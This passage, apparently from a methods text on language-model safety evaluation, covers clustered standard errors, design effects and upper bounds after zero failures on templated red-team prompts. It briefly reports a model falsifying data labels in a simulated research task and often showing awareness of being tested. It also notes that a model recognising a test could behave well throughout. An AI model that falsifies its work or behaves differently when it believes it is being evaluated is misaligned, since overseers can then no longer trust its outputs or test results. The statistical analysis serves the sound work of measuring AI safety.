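The correlation $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that lies between clusters. If template $j$ has its own failure rate $p_j$ and its prompts fail independently at that rate, the covariance between two of its prompts is the variance of $p_j$ across templates, so $\rho = \mathrm{Var}(p_j)/[p(1-p)]$. If half the templates always fail and the other half never do, $\rho = 1$. If half fail 5% of the time and half fail 15% of the time, $\rho$ is 0.028. With 50 prompts per template, even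 this small correlation gives a design effect of 2.4.

Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which approaches but never exceeds $k/\rho$ as $m$ grows. With $\rho = 0.2$, ten templates are equivalent to 36 independent prompts if each supplies ten prompts, and 48 if each supplies 100. The limit is 50, so the evaluator needs more templates to go higher.

If clusters differ in size, $m$ in the formula becomes $\sum_j m_j^2/n$, where $m_j$ is the size of cluster $j$. Anglin uses the average size as an approximation, which is inaccurate when one cluster is much larger than the rest. Suppose nine templates supply five prompts each and a tenth supplies 55. With $\rho = 0.2$, the average size of ten gives a design effect of 2.8, but the true value is 7.3.

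### The clustered standard error, worked by hand

An evaluator can estimate the error without estimating $\rho$ first. For each cluster, add up the deviations of its scores from the overall rate. These totals are nearly independent of one another, so the variance of their sum is close to the sum of their variances, and the square of each total estimates its variance. This gives

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(X_i - \hat p)\Big)^2}.$$

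Suppose ten templates with ten prompts each produce 6, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 failures. The overall failure rate is 20%, an average of two failures per template. The differences from that average are 4, 2, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, −1, −2 and −2, and their squares add up to 32. The clustered standard error is $\sqrt{32}/100 = 0.057$, while the usual formula gives $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/100} = 0.040$. The estimated design effect is the ratio of the two variances, which is 2, so the 100 prompts give about as much information as 50 independent ones. Solving $1 + 9\rho = 2$ gives a within-template correlation of $\rho = 0.11$. The 95% interval is 20% ± 11 percentage points, compared with ± 8 under the usual formula.

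Miller brought this method from the social sciences into language-model evaluation in 2024 and recommended that evaluators report the number of clusters next to the number of questions. On DROP, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, the largest of three ratios Miller calculated from Anthropic models' results. The others were 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, and 1.88 on MGSM. DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H about three. MGSM consists of 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. Its ratio corresponds to a design effect of 3.5 and a $\rho$ of about 0.28, so the 2,500 questions give about as much information as 700 independent ones.

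Later work has found both larger and smaller effects. In *DiagnosticIQ*, the maintenance benchmark, the correction widens an interval of ±1.2 percentage points to ±7.5. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers, and found a median variance ratio of 1.000. Few Arena prompts appear more than once, so there is almost no clustering by prompt to correct.

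### Comparing two systems

Clustering can make a comparison between two systems more precise if both answer the same prompts. A hard template raises both failure rates, and this shared effect cancels in the difference. The interval should be calculated as above, but using the difference between the two systems' scores on each prompt, summed within each cluster. Miller also gives this paired version.

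*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models that cite sources name individual people, used different methods for comparisons across prompts and within prompts. It had 2,400 responses, about 20 per prompt, and a $\rho$ of 0.258, which gave an effective sample size of 407. Comparisons between query languages used different prompts, so they needed the design effect. Comparisons between models used the same prompts, so applying the design effect would have widened intervals that should have been narrower. For these comparisons, the study instead shuffled the outcomes within each prompt 20,000 times to see how large a difference chance could produce.

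It also warns against pooling two groups of prompts to estimate $\rho$, because a real difference between the groups then looks like clustering. In one comparison of languages, pooling raised the estimated design effect from 3.83 to 5.35.

Pairing does not remove all dependence. If one model is better on some templates and worse on others, the score differences will be correlated within templates. When *DiagnosticIQ* compared its top two models on the same questions, a paired test that treated the questions as independent gave a p-value about three times too small.

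### Too few clusters

With few clusters, the clustered standard error is a noisy estimate and is too small on average. A simple correction multiplies it by $\sqrt{k/(k-1)}$ and replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value from Student's t distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. In the worked example, this widens the interval from ±11 to ±13.5 points.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how often such intervals contain the true rate in small evaluations. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the 1.96 in the usual interval when samples are large. They simulated clustered datasets of 3 to 100 questions with known success rates. In the smaller datasets, neither the naive interval nor Miller's clustered one reached its stated coverage. When every score is the same, the clustered standard error is zero.

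Their alternative is a hierarchical Bayesian model. It assumes that cluster $t$ has its own success rate $\theta_t$, drawn from a beta distribution with mean $\theta$ and concentration $d$, where $\theta$ is the overall rate. A large $d$ makes the clusters alike, and $\rho = 1/(d+1)$. Averaging over the unknown $\theta_t$ gives the number of successes in a cluster a beta-binomial distribution, which is a binomial with extra spread. The computation takes three steps:

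1. Draw many pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from the prior distributions.
2. Weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed cluster counts.
3. Resample the pairs in proportion to their weights, and take the middle 95% of the $\theta$ values as the interval.

This was the only method they tried whose coverage was right at every sample size. The comparison favours it, because they simulated the data from the same priors that the method assumes. With data from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally covered at least as well as the CLT ones. The prior on $d$ is an exponential distribution with mean 1, which gives $\rho$ a median of 0.59 and a probability of about one in 8,000 of being below 0.1. An evaluator who expects weak clustering should choose a prior that makes small values of $\rho$ more likely.

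Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for clustered data like theirs, but Anglin has since tested a simple one. It reduces the effective sample size further, to

$$n^*_{\text{eff}} = n_{\text{eff}}\left(\frac{1.96}{t_{k-1}}\right)^2,$$

and enters the result into the Wilson interval, an interval for a proportion that stays between 0 and 1. In the worked example, 50 becomes 37.5, and the interval runs from 10% to 35%.

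Anglin simulated a classifier that labels texts from different people, with an average accuracy of 90% and $\rho$ near 0.1. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the related Agresti–Coull interval had 93.0% coverage when adjusted only for effective sample size, and 94.7% when the t correction was added as well.

The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters with replacement, did worse. Its coverage was below 90% with fewer than 20 people. Adding an artificial person with one success and one failure raised coverage to 91.7% at 20 people. Resampling the texts within each chosen person as well raised it to 94.7%, but the intervals from this version were too wide when people supplied only about three texts each.

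*Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) develops further methods for regression with few or very unequal clusters. Some use the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each cluster left out in turn. For a simple average over $k$ clusters of equal size, the jackknife reproduces the $\sqrt{k/(k-1)}$ correction.

### Borrowing the correlation from earlier results

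A test set with very few sources contains little information about how much sources differ. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, asked whether other data can supply that information. The main experiment used GSM-Symbolic, which turns grade-school maths questions into templates and produces many versions of each. Each design spread 100 problems over a different number of templates. For each design, Qiu drew 1,000 such sets of problems and scored a small maths model on each set. The table gives the results for pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt.

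| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of score (points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval | Coverage of cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in every design, while the real spread more than tripled. With ten templates, a difference of ten points between two models could easily be due to chance.

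Qiu then estimated $\rho$ on templates from 15 questions and predicted the spread on templates from the other 85. The estimate was 0.74, so extra variants of a template added little information. Multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$ restored coverage to between 93% and 98% in the designs with several problems per template. This factor is 2.8 for the 10 × 10 design.

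The same factor predicted the growth in spread less accurately. Qiu measured a ratio of 3.52 between the spreads of the 10 × 10 and 100 × 1 designs. The prediction was off because the 100-template design used much of a finite pool, including 30 of the 40 hardest templates. Drawing $t$ of $T$ templates without replacement multiplies the variance between templates by about $1 - t/T$, which made the 100-template scores unusually stable. With this correction, the predicted ratio was 3.49. The correction is appropriate for estimating the score on the existing pool. But safety claims usually extend to templates nobody has written yet, and for those claims the correction would make the interval too narrow.

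Such predictions can guide test design. If a team wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points from 100 problems, 50 templates with two problems each are enough. A team limited to ten templates would gain almost nothing from more problems per template, since going from five to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

Qiu's second test used the published results of 129 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. Clustering was much weaker here, with a $\rho$ of about 0.037. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave about as much information as 26 random ones. Using results from ten systems, Qiu predicted the typical increase for the other 119 to within 3% when the tasks came from at least two repositories. Widening the ordinary interval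 by the estimated design effect gave 94–95% coverage, even when all 40 tasks came from one repository.

On the same designs, the cluster bootstrap's coverage fell from 91% with eight repositories to 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With one repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width. With two, a resample contains the first repository twice, the second twice, or one of each, so the interval runs from one repository's success rate to the other's. It contains the true rate only if the two repositories' rates lie on opposite sides of the true rate, which happens about half the time.

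The value of $\rho$ is specific to a model and benchmark, so one borrowed from another evaluation may not apply. On SWE-bench, $\rho$ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most systems. On GSM-Symbolic, estimates from only six questions gave predictions that were off by as much as 38%, and Qiu recommends at least 15 sources.

The correction did not work for pass@16, the probability that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. The widened intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. One likely reason is that estimates of $\rho$ for this measure were unstable, ranging from 0 to 0.61. Qiu could not rule out that the simple factor also fails to account for part of the sampling design. Attack success rates that count the best of many attempts have the same mathematical form, so evaluators should not assume the correction works for them either.

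The formula can fit well even when shared sources do not cause the extra variance. Qiu applied it to MATH-500, a set of maths problems, using combinations of subject and difficulty level as the clusters. It predicted 3.14 times the usual spread, close to the measured 2.87. But the extra spread came from letting the mix of subjects and levels change between draws. When Qiu held the mix fixed, the ordinary interval covered the true value 99% of the time. An evaluator should therefore fix the mix by stratified sampling before measuring $\rho$ for the templates or sources that still vary.

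### Clusters in safety tests

Keough measured a correlation of 0.171 between responses to the same prompt in the audit of flattery in Gemini models. This gives a design effect of 5.15, so the audit's 8,830 responses have an effective sample size of about 1,716, and its published intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow. The main comparison between model generations remained highly significant when Keough repeated it on per-prompt averages.

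With $\rho = 0.171$, 350 prompts can give an effective sample size of up to $350/0.171$, or about 2,050, so a value of 1,716 is possible. The 1,716 depends on the estimated correlation, and a bound that assumes nothing about $\rho$ has to use 350. It also applies only to an average over all eight model variants and three system-prompt conditions. For one variant in one condition, there is roughly one response per prompt, so the sample is 350 cases. Even these may not be independent, because a language model wrote most of the prompts from ten examples in each of seven categories.

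In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used templates to expand 200 harmful requests from HarmBench into 216,486 prompts, harmful and harmless, in 60 languages. They computed bootstrap intervals by resampling whole families of prompts with a common origin. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 5.3% of translated attacks succeeded, with an interval from 4.5% to 6.1%. About 3,000 independent prompts would give an interval of the same width, so the variants helped, but far less than their number suggests. Where a model failed on none of the original 200 requests, the bootstrap gave an interval from 0% to 0%, which cannot be right.

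Some published results do not include enough information to calculate a design effect. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. For one of the four, this happened in about half of the sampled responses. The card does not give the total number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response or its design effect.

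### Repeated grading by one judge

Many evaluators have a language model grade each response several times and average the grades. The grades of one response form a cluster. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 grades from seven open-weight models. Each model judged ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference solution, under three prompts. On the benchmark's easier half, the correlation between grades of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten grades carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

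Grading the same response more times hardly helps, because the effective number of grades per response cannot exceed $1/\rho$. For the least correlated judge under the standard prompt, going from ten grades to 20 would raise the effective number only from 1.81 to 1.89. With $\rho = 0.8$, grading 100 responses ten times each is equivalent to about 122 independent grades, while grading 1,000 responses once each gives 1,000.

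Ignoring the correlation can also bias estimates of the judge's accuracy. A common statistical model infers a judge's error rates from its repeated grades, without human labels, and assumes that its errors are independent. A judge that makes the same mistake ten times therefore looks reliable. Zhang and Martinez fitted this model in 42 settings and compared its estimates with human labels. The model underestimated the total error rate in every setting, and its 95% intervals for how often the judge accepted wrong answers never contained the value from the human labels.

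Replacing the binomial distribution with a beta-binomial raised coverage to about 90% on the easier half and 57% on the harder half. Most of the remaining failures came from judges that could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. No statistical model of the grades alone can correct this, so the evaluator needs some human labels.

### When nobody has labelled the clusters

Some test sets do not record which prompts share a source. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) infer groups of related prompts from embeddings, which are vectors that lie close together when the texts are similar. They assume that all prompts in a group have the same success rate, and they average the groups with equal weight. They treat the number of groups as unknown and use the scores to determine which numbers are plausible. On four sets of attacks from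 the security-testing tool Garak, they found that treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

Prompts with similar wording may get different results, and prompts that look different may exploit the same weakness. If the method puts related prompts in separate groups, the interval will be too narrow. Weighting groups equally also changes the quantity being estimated, since a group of 50 near-copies counts as much as one unusual prompt. On attacks that try to make a model print terminal control codes, the plain average for one model was 31%. The inferred groups gave 26%, with an interval from 24% to 28%, while groups labelled by people gave 20%.

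That interval is also narrower than the naive one, which ran from 22% to 40%, even though the method assumes fewer independent samples. It is narrower because it accounts for uncertainty about the success rate in each group but not for how the result might change if the benchmark contained different groups. With enough repeated runs, its width would shrink towards zero however few groups there were. It therefore describes the existing groups and gives no guarantee for new kinds of attack. For new attacks, an evaluator could instead use the inferred groups in the clustered standard error, try several groupings, and report the widest interval.

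### Overlapping groups and Janson's inequality

Clusters can also overlap. Suppose an evaluator combines 40 templates with 25 dangerous topics to make 1,000 prompts. Each prompt shares its template with 24 others and its topic with 39 others, so the prompts can't be divided into separate clusters without splitting up some that are related.

A dependency graph can represent the dependence between test cases that share a template or source, with one point for each case and a line between any two that may depend on each other. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, require that any two non-overlapping sets of cases with no line between them be independent. The evaluator needs to know only which cases could be related, which is often much easier to establish than how strongly they are related.

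Janson's *Large Deviations for Sums of Partly Dependent Random Variables* derives a bound by splitting the sum of the scores into sums of independent variables. The split weakens the bound by an amount that depends on the fractional chromatic number, $\chi^*$. *Concentration Inequalities in Locally Dependent Spaces* (2012) defines $\chi^*$ in terms of randomly picked sets of cases with no lines between them. It is the smallest number for which some way of picking these sets gives every case a chance of at least $1/\chi^*$ of being picked. For independent cases, we can pick all of them every time, so $\chi^* = 1$.

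Suppose for simplicity that every set picked has the same size, $n/\chi^*$, and that every case has the same chance. The overall rate $\hat p$ is then the average of the rates $\hat p_S$ over the possible sets $S$. Because the exponential function is convex, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials:

$$E\big[e^{\lambda(\hat p - p)}\big] \le \text{average over } S \text{ of } E\big[e^{\lambda(\hat p_S - p)}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2\chi^*/(8n)}.$$

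The last step applies Hoeffding's argument to each set, which contains $n/\chi^*$ independent cases. Markov's inequality and the best choice of $\lambda$ then give Janson's inequality, which *Hölder-type inequalities and their applications to concentration and correlation bounds* (2015) also proves by another route:

$$P(\hat p - p \ge t) \le e^{-2nt^2/\chi^*}.$$

This is Hoeffding's bound with $n$ divided by $\chi^*$. For separate clusters of size $m$, a set with no lines between its cases can contain at most one case from each cluster. Picking one case at random from every cluster gives each case a $1/m$ chance of being picked, and no method can give every case a higher chance. So $\chi^* = m$, and the bound uses $n/m$, the number of clusters. The design effect also equals $m$ when $\rho = 1$, so Janson's inequality allows for the worst possibility, that all the cases in a cluster are copies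 of one another.

In the example with templates and topics, a set of prompts with no lines between them can use each topic only once, so it contains at most 25 prompts. This gives $\chi^* = 1{,}000/25 = 40$ and a 95% interval of ±27 percentage points. When $\chi^*$ is hard to calculate, Zhang and Amini suggest replacing it with one plus the largest number of lines at any case. Here this is 64, which widens the interval to ±34 points.

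Estimating the correlations would give a much narrower interval. If prompts that share a template or a topic have correlation 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 24 \times 0.1 + 39 \times 0.1 = 7.3$. The effective sample size is then 137, and the usual 95% half-width is at most 8 points. Unlike Janson's interval, this one relies on the estimated correlations and a normal approximation.

Janson's bound is loose when only a few cases are dependent, because one large cluster determines $\chi^*$ for the whole test set. *When Janson meets McDiarmid* (2021), which proves a sharper bound, gives an example with three mutually dependent cases and six independent ones. Here $\chi^* = 3$, so Janson's bound gives the precision of $9/3 = 3$ independent cases. We can get a tighter bound by adding the three dependent scores and treating the total as a single variable with range 3. The squared ranges then add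 up to $9 + 6 = 15$, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the precision of $81/15 = 5.4$ independent cases. For $n$ cases in separate clusters of sizes $m_j$, the same calculation gives $n^2/\sum_j m_j^2$.

Like Hoeffding's inequality, this form of Janson's bound does not depend on how rare failures are. Janson also proved versions that use the variance of the scores, and these are tighter for a system that rarely fails.

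## What zero failures prove when test cases are related

Many safety claims rest on a test in which the system never failed. In that case, the clustered standard error and the bootstrap can't give a useful upper limit on the failure rate, because both produce an interval of zero width. The limit has to come from the probability of a run without failures at each possible failure rate.

### The rule of three

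For $n$ independent cases without a failure, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives

$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the limit is about $3/n$, which is called the rule of three. For 520 prompts it gives 0.58%, and the exact limit is 0.57%. A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, so the 3 becomes 3.7. C3LLM used a two-sided interval, so its upper limit after 50 clean sessions was 7.1% rather than 5.8%.

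The rule came into AI evaluation from medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits the seminal discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), who warned doctors that seeing no adverse events does not mean the risk is zero.

The upper limit on the failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a case. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes an evaluation protocol, tested how often its evaluator accepts a signal that isn't real. It found no false acceptances on 20 physical components, which puts the upper limit on the false-acceptance rate at 13.9%. Counting each component separately under each operating regime gives 54 cases, still with no false acceptances, and lowers the limit to 5.4%. The paper bases the protocol's safety claim on the 20 components and treats the count of 54 as descriptive.

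### How far a clean result shifts the odds

The odds calculation that Kaur applies to red-team campaigns also works for a fixed benchmark. Suppose an unsafe system fails at rate $p_u$ and an acceptable one at $rp_u$, where $r$ is less than 1. Zero failures in $n$ independent cases multiply the odds by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-rp_u}\right)^n.$$

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest shift that a single result can produce within a given testing budget. For a fixed benchmark, no result favours safety more strongly than zero failures, so the ceiling on evidence for safety is $\Lambda_0$ at the largest $n$ the budget allows. To multiply the odds by $\tau$ or less, the evaluator needs about $-\ln\tau/[p_u(1-r)]$ cases. The table gives Kaur's exact sample sizes for $r = 0.5$.

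| What zero failures should achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Occur less than 5% of the time at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough for the first three rows of the table at a failure rate of 1 in 100, but for no row at 1 in 1,000. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. If no one can run more than 100,000 cases, a clean result cannot even halve the odds for failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that safety claims about such rare failures need other kinds of evidence.

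The size of shift needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds, and who considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs the shift in the hundredfold row.

The choice of $r$ also matters. If an unsafe system fails on 1% of prompts, 299 prompts without a failure cut the odds that the system is unsafe twentyfold when the alternative is a system that never fails, but only 4.5-fold when the alternative fails on 0.5%.

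A single failure can be evidence that a system is safe. With 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of 1%, an unsafe system would fail about five times. Zero failures then cut the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of 13.7, and one failure cuts them by a factor of 6.8. Kaur reports that zero failures carry 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure in this case. At an unsafe rate of 0.1%, zero failures cut the odds by a factor of only 1.3, while one failure raises them by a factor of 1.5.

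All these sample sizes assume nearly independent trials. Kaur points out that when prompts share templates, a run with no failures becomes more likely at any given failure rate, so the same number of prompts gives weaker evidence that the rate is low.

### The chance that a whole cluster passes

The beta-binomial model from the previous section shows how much less zero failures prove when test cases are related. Let $p_j$ be the failure rate of template $j$, drawn from a beta distribution with mean $p$ and concentration $d = (1-\rho)/\rho$. The chance that $m$ prompts from one template all pass is the average of $(1-p_j)^m$ over this distribution.

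To calculate it, take the prompts one at a time. The first passes with probability $1-p$. Each pass makes it more likely that this template has a low failure rate. After $s$ passes, Bayes' rule gives another beta distribution, and the next prompt passes with probability $[d(1-p)+s]/(d+s)$. Multiplying these probabilities gives

$$P(\text{no failure in } m \text{ prompts}) = \prod_{s=0}^{m-1}\frac{d(1-p)+s}{d+s} = \prod_{s=0}^{m-1}\left(1-\frac{dp}{d+s}\right).$$

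*Markov counting models for correlated binary responses* (2013) gives an equivalent product for any number of failures.

When failures are rare, the logarithm of each factor is close to $-dp/(d+s)$, so the cluster provides about as much evidence as $\sum_s d/(d+s)$ independent prompts. With $\rho = 0.1$, $d$ is 9, so the first prompt counts as 1 independent prompt, the second as 0.9 and the thirtieth as 0.24. Together, 30 prompts count as about 13.6.

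Adding prompts to a cluster keeps adding evidence, but very slowly. *When More Sampling Hurts* derives the same behaviour for repeated attempts at one problem, where the chance of seeing no success falls only as a power of the number of attempts. Here, 100 prompts from one template would provide as much evidence as 23 independent ones.

### An example with 100 templates

Suppose an evaluator draws 100 templates independently, writes 30 prompts from each, and sees no failures in the 3,000 prompts. The intraclass correlation is 0.1. There are at least four ways to calculate an upper limit:

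- Treating all the prompts as independent gives $3/3{,}000$, or 0.10%.
- The beta-binomial model makes the test worth $100 \times 13.6 = 1{,}360$ prompts, which gives 0.22%.
- The design effect is $1 + 29 \times 0.1 = 3.9$, so the effective sample size is 769. Putting this into the rule of three gives 0.39%.
- Counting each template once gives 0 of 100, or 3%.

All four calculations give the same limit for templates. A template fails if at least one of its 30 prompts fails. Since the templates are independent and none failed, the probability that a template fails is at most 2.95%, with 95% confidence. The limit on the failure rate per prompt is 2.95% times the average number of failures in a failing template, divided by 30. The per-prompt limits differ because each calculation uses a different assumed average.

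| Assumption about prompts from one template | Failures per failing template | Upper limit on $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| They fail independently, all at rate $p$ | 1.0 | 0.10% |
| Beta-binomial with $\rho = 0.1$ | 2.2 | 0.22% |
| Any dependence with $\rho = 0.1$ | at most 4.0 | 0.39% |
| Any dependence at all | at most 30 | 3.0% |

The third row follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If $K$ is the number of failures in a template, the average of $K$ among failing templates is at most

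$$\frac{E[K^2]}{E[K]} = 1+(m-1)\big[\rho+(1-\rho)p\big],$$

which is almost exactly the design effect when $p$ is small. Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, because the formula requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends the beta-binomial instead. For runs with no failures, though, the shortcut is the more cautious of the two. It needs only the right value of $\rho$, while the beta-binomial also needs the right shape for the distribution of template failure rates.

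That shape can matter as much as the correlation. Suppose most templates never fail and each of the others fails on about 10% of its prompts. This also gives $\rho = 0.1$, but the upper limit is 0.32%. If instead a very few templates always fail and the rest share one low rate, the limit is 0.11%. The q-power model, another distribution in *Markov counting models*, gives 0.13% for the same correlation.

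The 0.32% is the worst case when prompts fail independently given their template's rate. The quadratic in $p_j$ that equals $(1-p_j)^{30}$ at zero and is tangent to it at the higher of the two failure rates lies on or above it everywhere between 0 and 1. The average of a quadratic depends only on the mean and variance of $p_j$, so no other distribution with the same $p$ and $\rho$ can make a clean run more likely.

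Clustering also reduces how much clean prompts change Kaur's odds. If the unsafe rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, 3,000 independent clean prompts cut the odds by a factor of 4.5. Under the beta-binomial, with $\rho = 0.1$ for both systems, the factor is 2.0. Adding templates again helps more than adding prompts. Another 100 templates would lower the limit from 0.22% to 0.11%, while another 30 prompts for each existing template would lower it only to 0.16%.

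### Finding a value for ρ

An evaluator cannot estimate $\rho$ from a run without failures. All the scores are identical, so there is no variance to split into between-template and within-template parts, and a failure rate near zero fits the data whatever $\rho$ is. The evaluator has to take a value of $\rho$ from other data, as in the previous section, or use the 3% limit, which doesn't require one.

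Different borrowed values of $\rho$ can give very different limits. In the example, the beta-binomial limit is 0.15% with the 0.037 Qiu found for software repositories, 0.30% with Keough's 0.171 for flattery, and 1.3% with the 0.74 for templates of maths questions.

If the model fails on one prompt from a template, it fails on a second prompt from that template with probability $p + \rho(1-p)$, which is close to $\rho$ when failures are rare. If $\rho$ is 0.1, a template that has produced one failure produces another about one time in ten. For a jailbreak template that works with almost any request, $\rho$ would be close to 1. To estimate $\rho$, an evaluator can find failures in an older or less protected model and test more prompts from the same templates, but has to assume that failures in the safer model cluster no more strongly than in that one.

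Even the 3% limit assumes independent templates, which is wrong if one cause affects the whole run. Banks have a similar problem with loans that have never defaulted, since one recession can affect every borrower. In *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, allowing for correlated defaults makes the upper bound on the default probability six times as large at 99.9% confidence. In AI testing, the common cause could be that the model recognises the test. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of behaving well throughout for this reason, a clean result can cut the odds that the model is unsafe at most tenfold, however many prompts the test contains.

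### Two failure rates in the Claude 2 model card

When a test samples several responses per prompt, a report can easily confuse the rate per prompt with the rate per response. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports four flagged prompts out of 328, which supports an estimate of only the rate per prompt. Kaur gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for that rate.

Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the rate per response has a denominator of 1,640. Dividing 4 by 1,640 gives 0.24%, but the 4 is a count of prompts, not responses. The number of bad responses is missing, but we can bound it. The prompt that disrupted the model about half the time accounts for two or three. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, each of the other three prompts accounts for between one and five. The total is then between 5 and 18, so the measured rate is between 0.30% and 1.10%.

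Kaur considers the rate per response more relevant to deployment, because users receive responses. The rate per prompt, like the per-scenario rate for sessions, depends on how many times each prompt or scenario is tried. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled 20 responses per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B and found that a single response matched the majority verdict only 92.5% of the time. In its launch announcement for Claude 2, Anthropic reported only that the model was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses in an internal red-teaming evaluation, and gave neither rate.

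### Zero failures in recent system cards

Kaur reviewed nine public documents on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025, and found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents described the dependence between test cases. Two system cards from September 2026 give exact counts for some results but no intraclass correlation for the zero-failure results below.

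OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, in which a monitoring model flagged none of Astra's runs at the highest severity. If the tasks were independent, the upper limit on the rate of such flags would be 0.0055%, or about 1 in 18,000. But tasks from the same employee or project are probably related. If each employee supplied 50 tasks and $\rho$ were 0.1, the beta-binomial limit would be 0.016%. If the monitor catches only half of the severe cases, the limits on the rate of severe behaviour are twice as high as these limits on flags.

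The card also includes a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. In another 20,000 runs, the prompts explained the harm false labels would do, and Astra falsified none. This gives an upper limit of 0.015% on the falsification rate for that task. For a claim about research tasks in general, the 20,000 runs are a single cluster, and zero failures in one cluster gives an upper limit of 95%. Apollo gave the low rates little weight, partly because Astra often expressed awareness of being tested.

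Other zeros in the card come without a denominator. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking problems and planted two services it was not authorised to attack. Astra never attacked them. OpenAI reports this as "0% of cases" on its launch page, and adds in the system card that a zero rate in this test does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. If each planted service counts as one trial, 0 of 2 gives an upper limit of 78%.

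Another test measured harmful side effects in simulated workplaces. Astra disrupted services in 0.0% of cases without a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, and in 0.3% with it. The policy is unlikely to have caused disruptions, so the 0.0% probably does not mean the true rate was lower without it. If the 0.3% represents one failure, the test had between 286 and 400 cases, and zero failures in that many cases would give an upper limit of 0.7% to 1.0% on the true rate.

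Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives margins of error for most rates in its main safety tests, but not the number of prompts. Perfect scores have no margin. For example, Fable 5.1 scored 100% in child-safety conversations on Claude.ai, while Fable 5 scored 98% ± 2%. The card does describe the clusters in one new test of influence operations, which has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. A model that passed all 160 conversations would have an upper limit on its failure rate of 1.9% if the conversations were independent, and 17% if each scenario counted as one observation.

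Kaur proposes a reporting template that would let readers do these calculations themselves. It includes the unit of analysis, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of responses per prompt, and an estimate or upper bound for $\rho$. For the example with 100 prompt templates, an evaluator could report no failures in 3,000 prompts, with 30 prompts from each template and one response per prompt. The evaluator could then report an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.39% if $\rho$ is at most 0.1, and 3% if $\rho$ is unknown.

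## Bounds for one long stream of interactions

A deployment log in time order or the record of an agent that works on one task for weeks has no independent restarts, so any step may depend on all the earlier ones. If an evaluator counts each independent session as one trial, the whole stream is a single trial, which gives no useful limit on a failure rate. A better bound needs an assumption in place of restarts, usually that dependence weakens as the gap between steps grows, so that steps far apart are almost independent.

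### Stationarity and mixing

Let $Z_t$ be what the evaluator records at step $t$. The sequence is stationary if shifting it in time leaves its distribution unchanged, so that $(Z_t, \dots, Z_{t+m})$ has the same distribution as $(Z_{t+k}, \dots, Z_{t+m+k})$ for any $t$, $m$ and $k$. Every step then has the same failure probability $p$, but the steps can still depend on one another.

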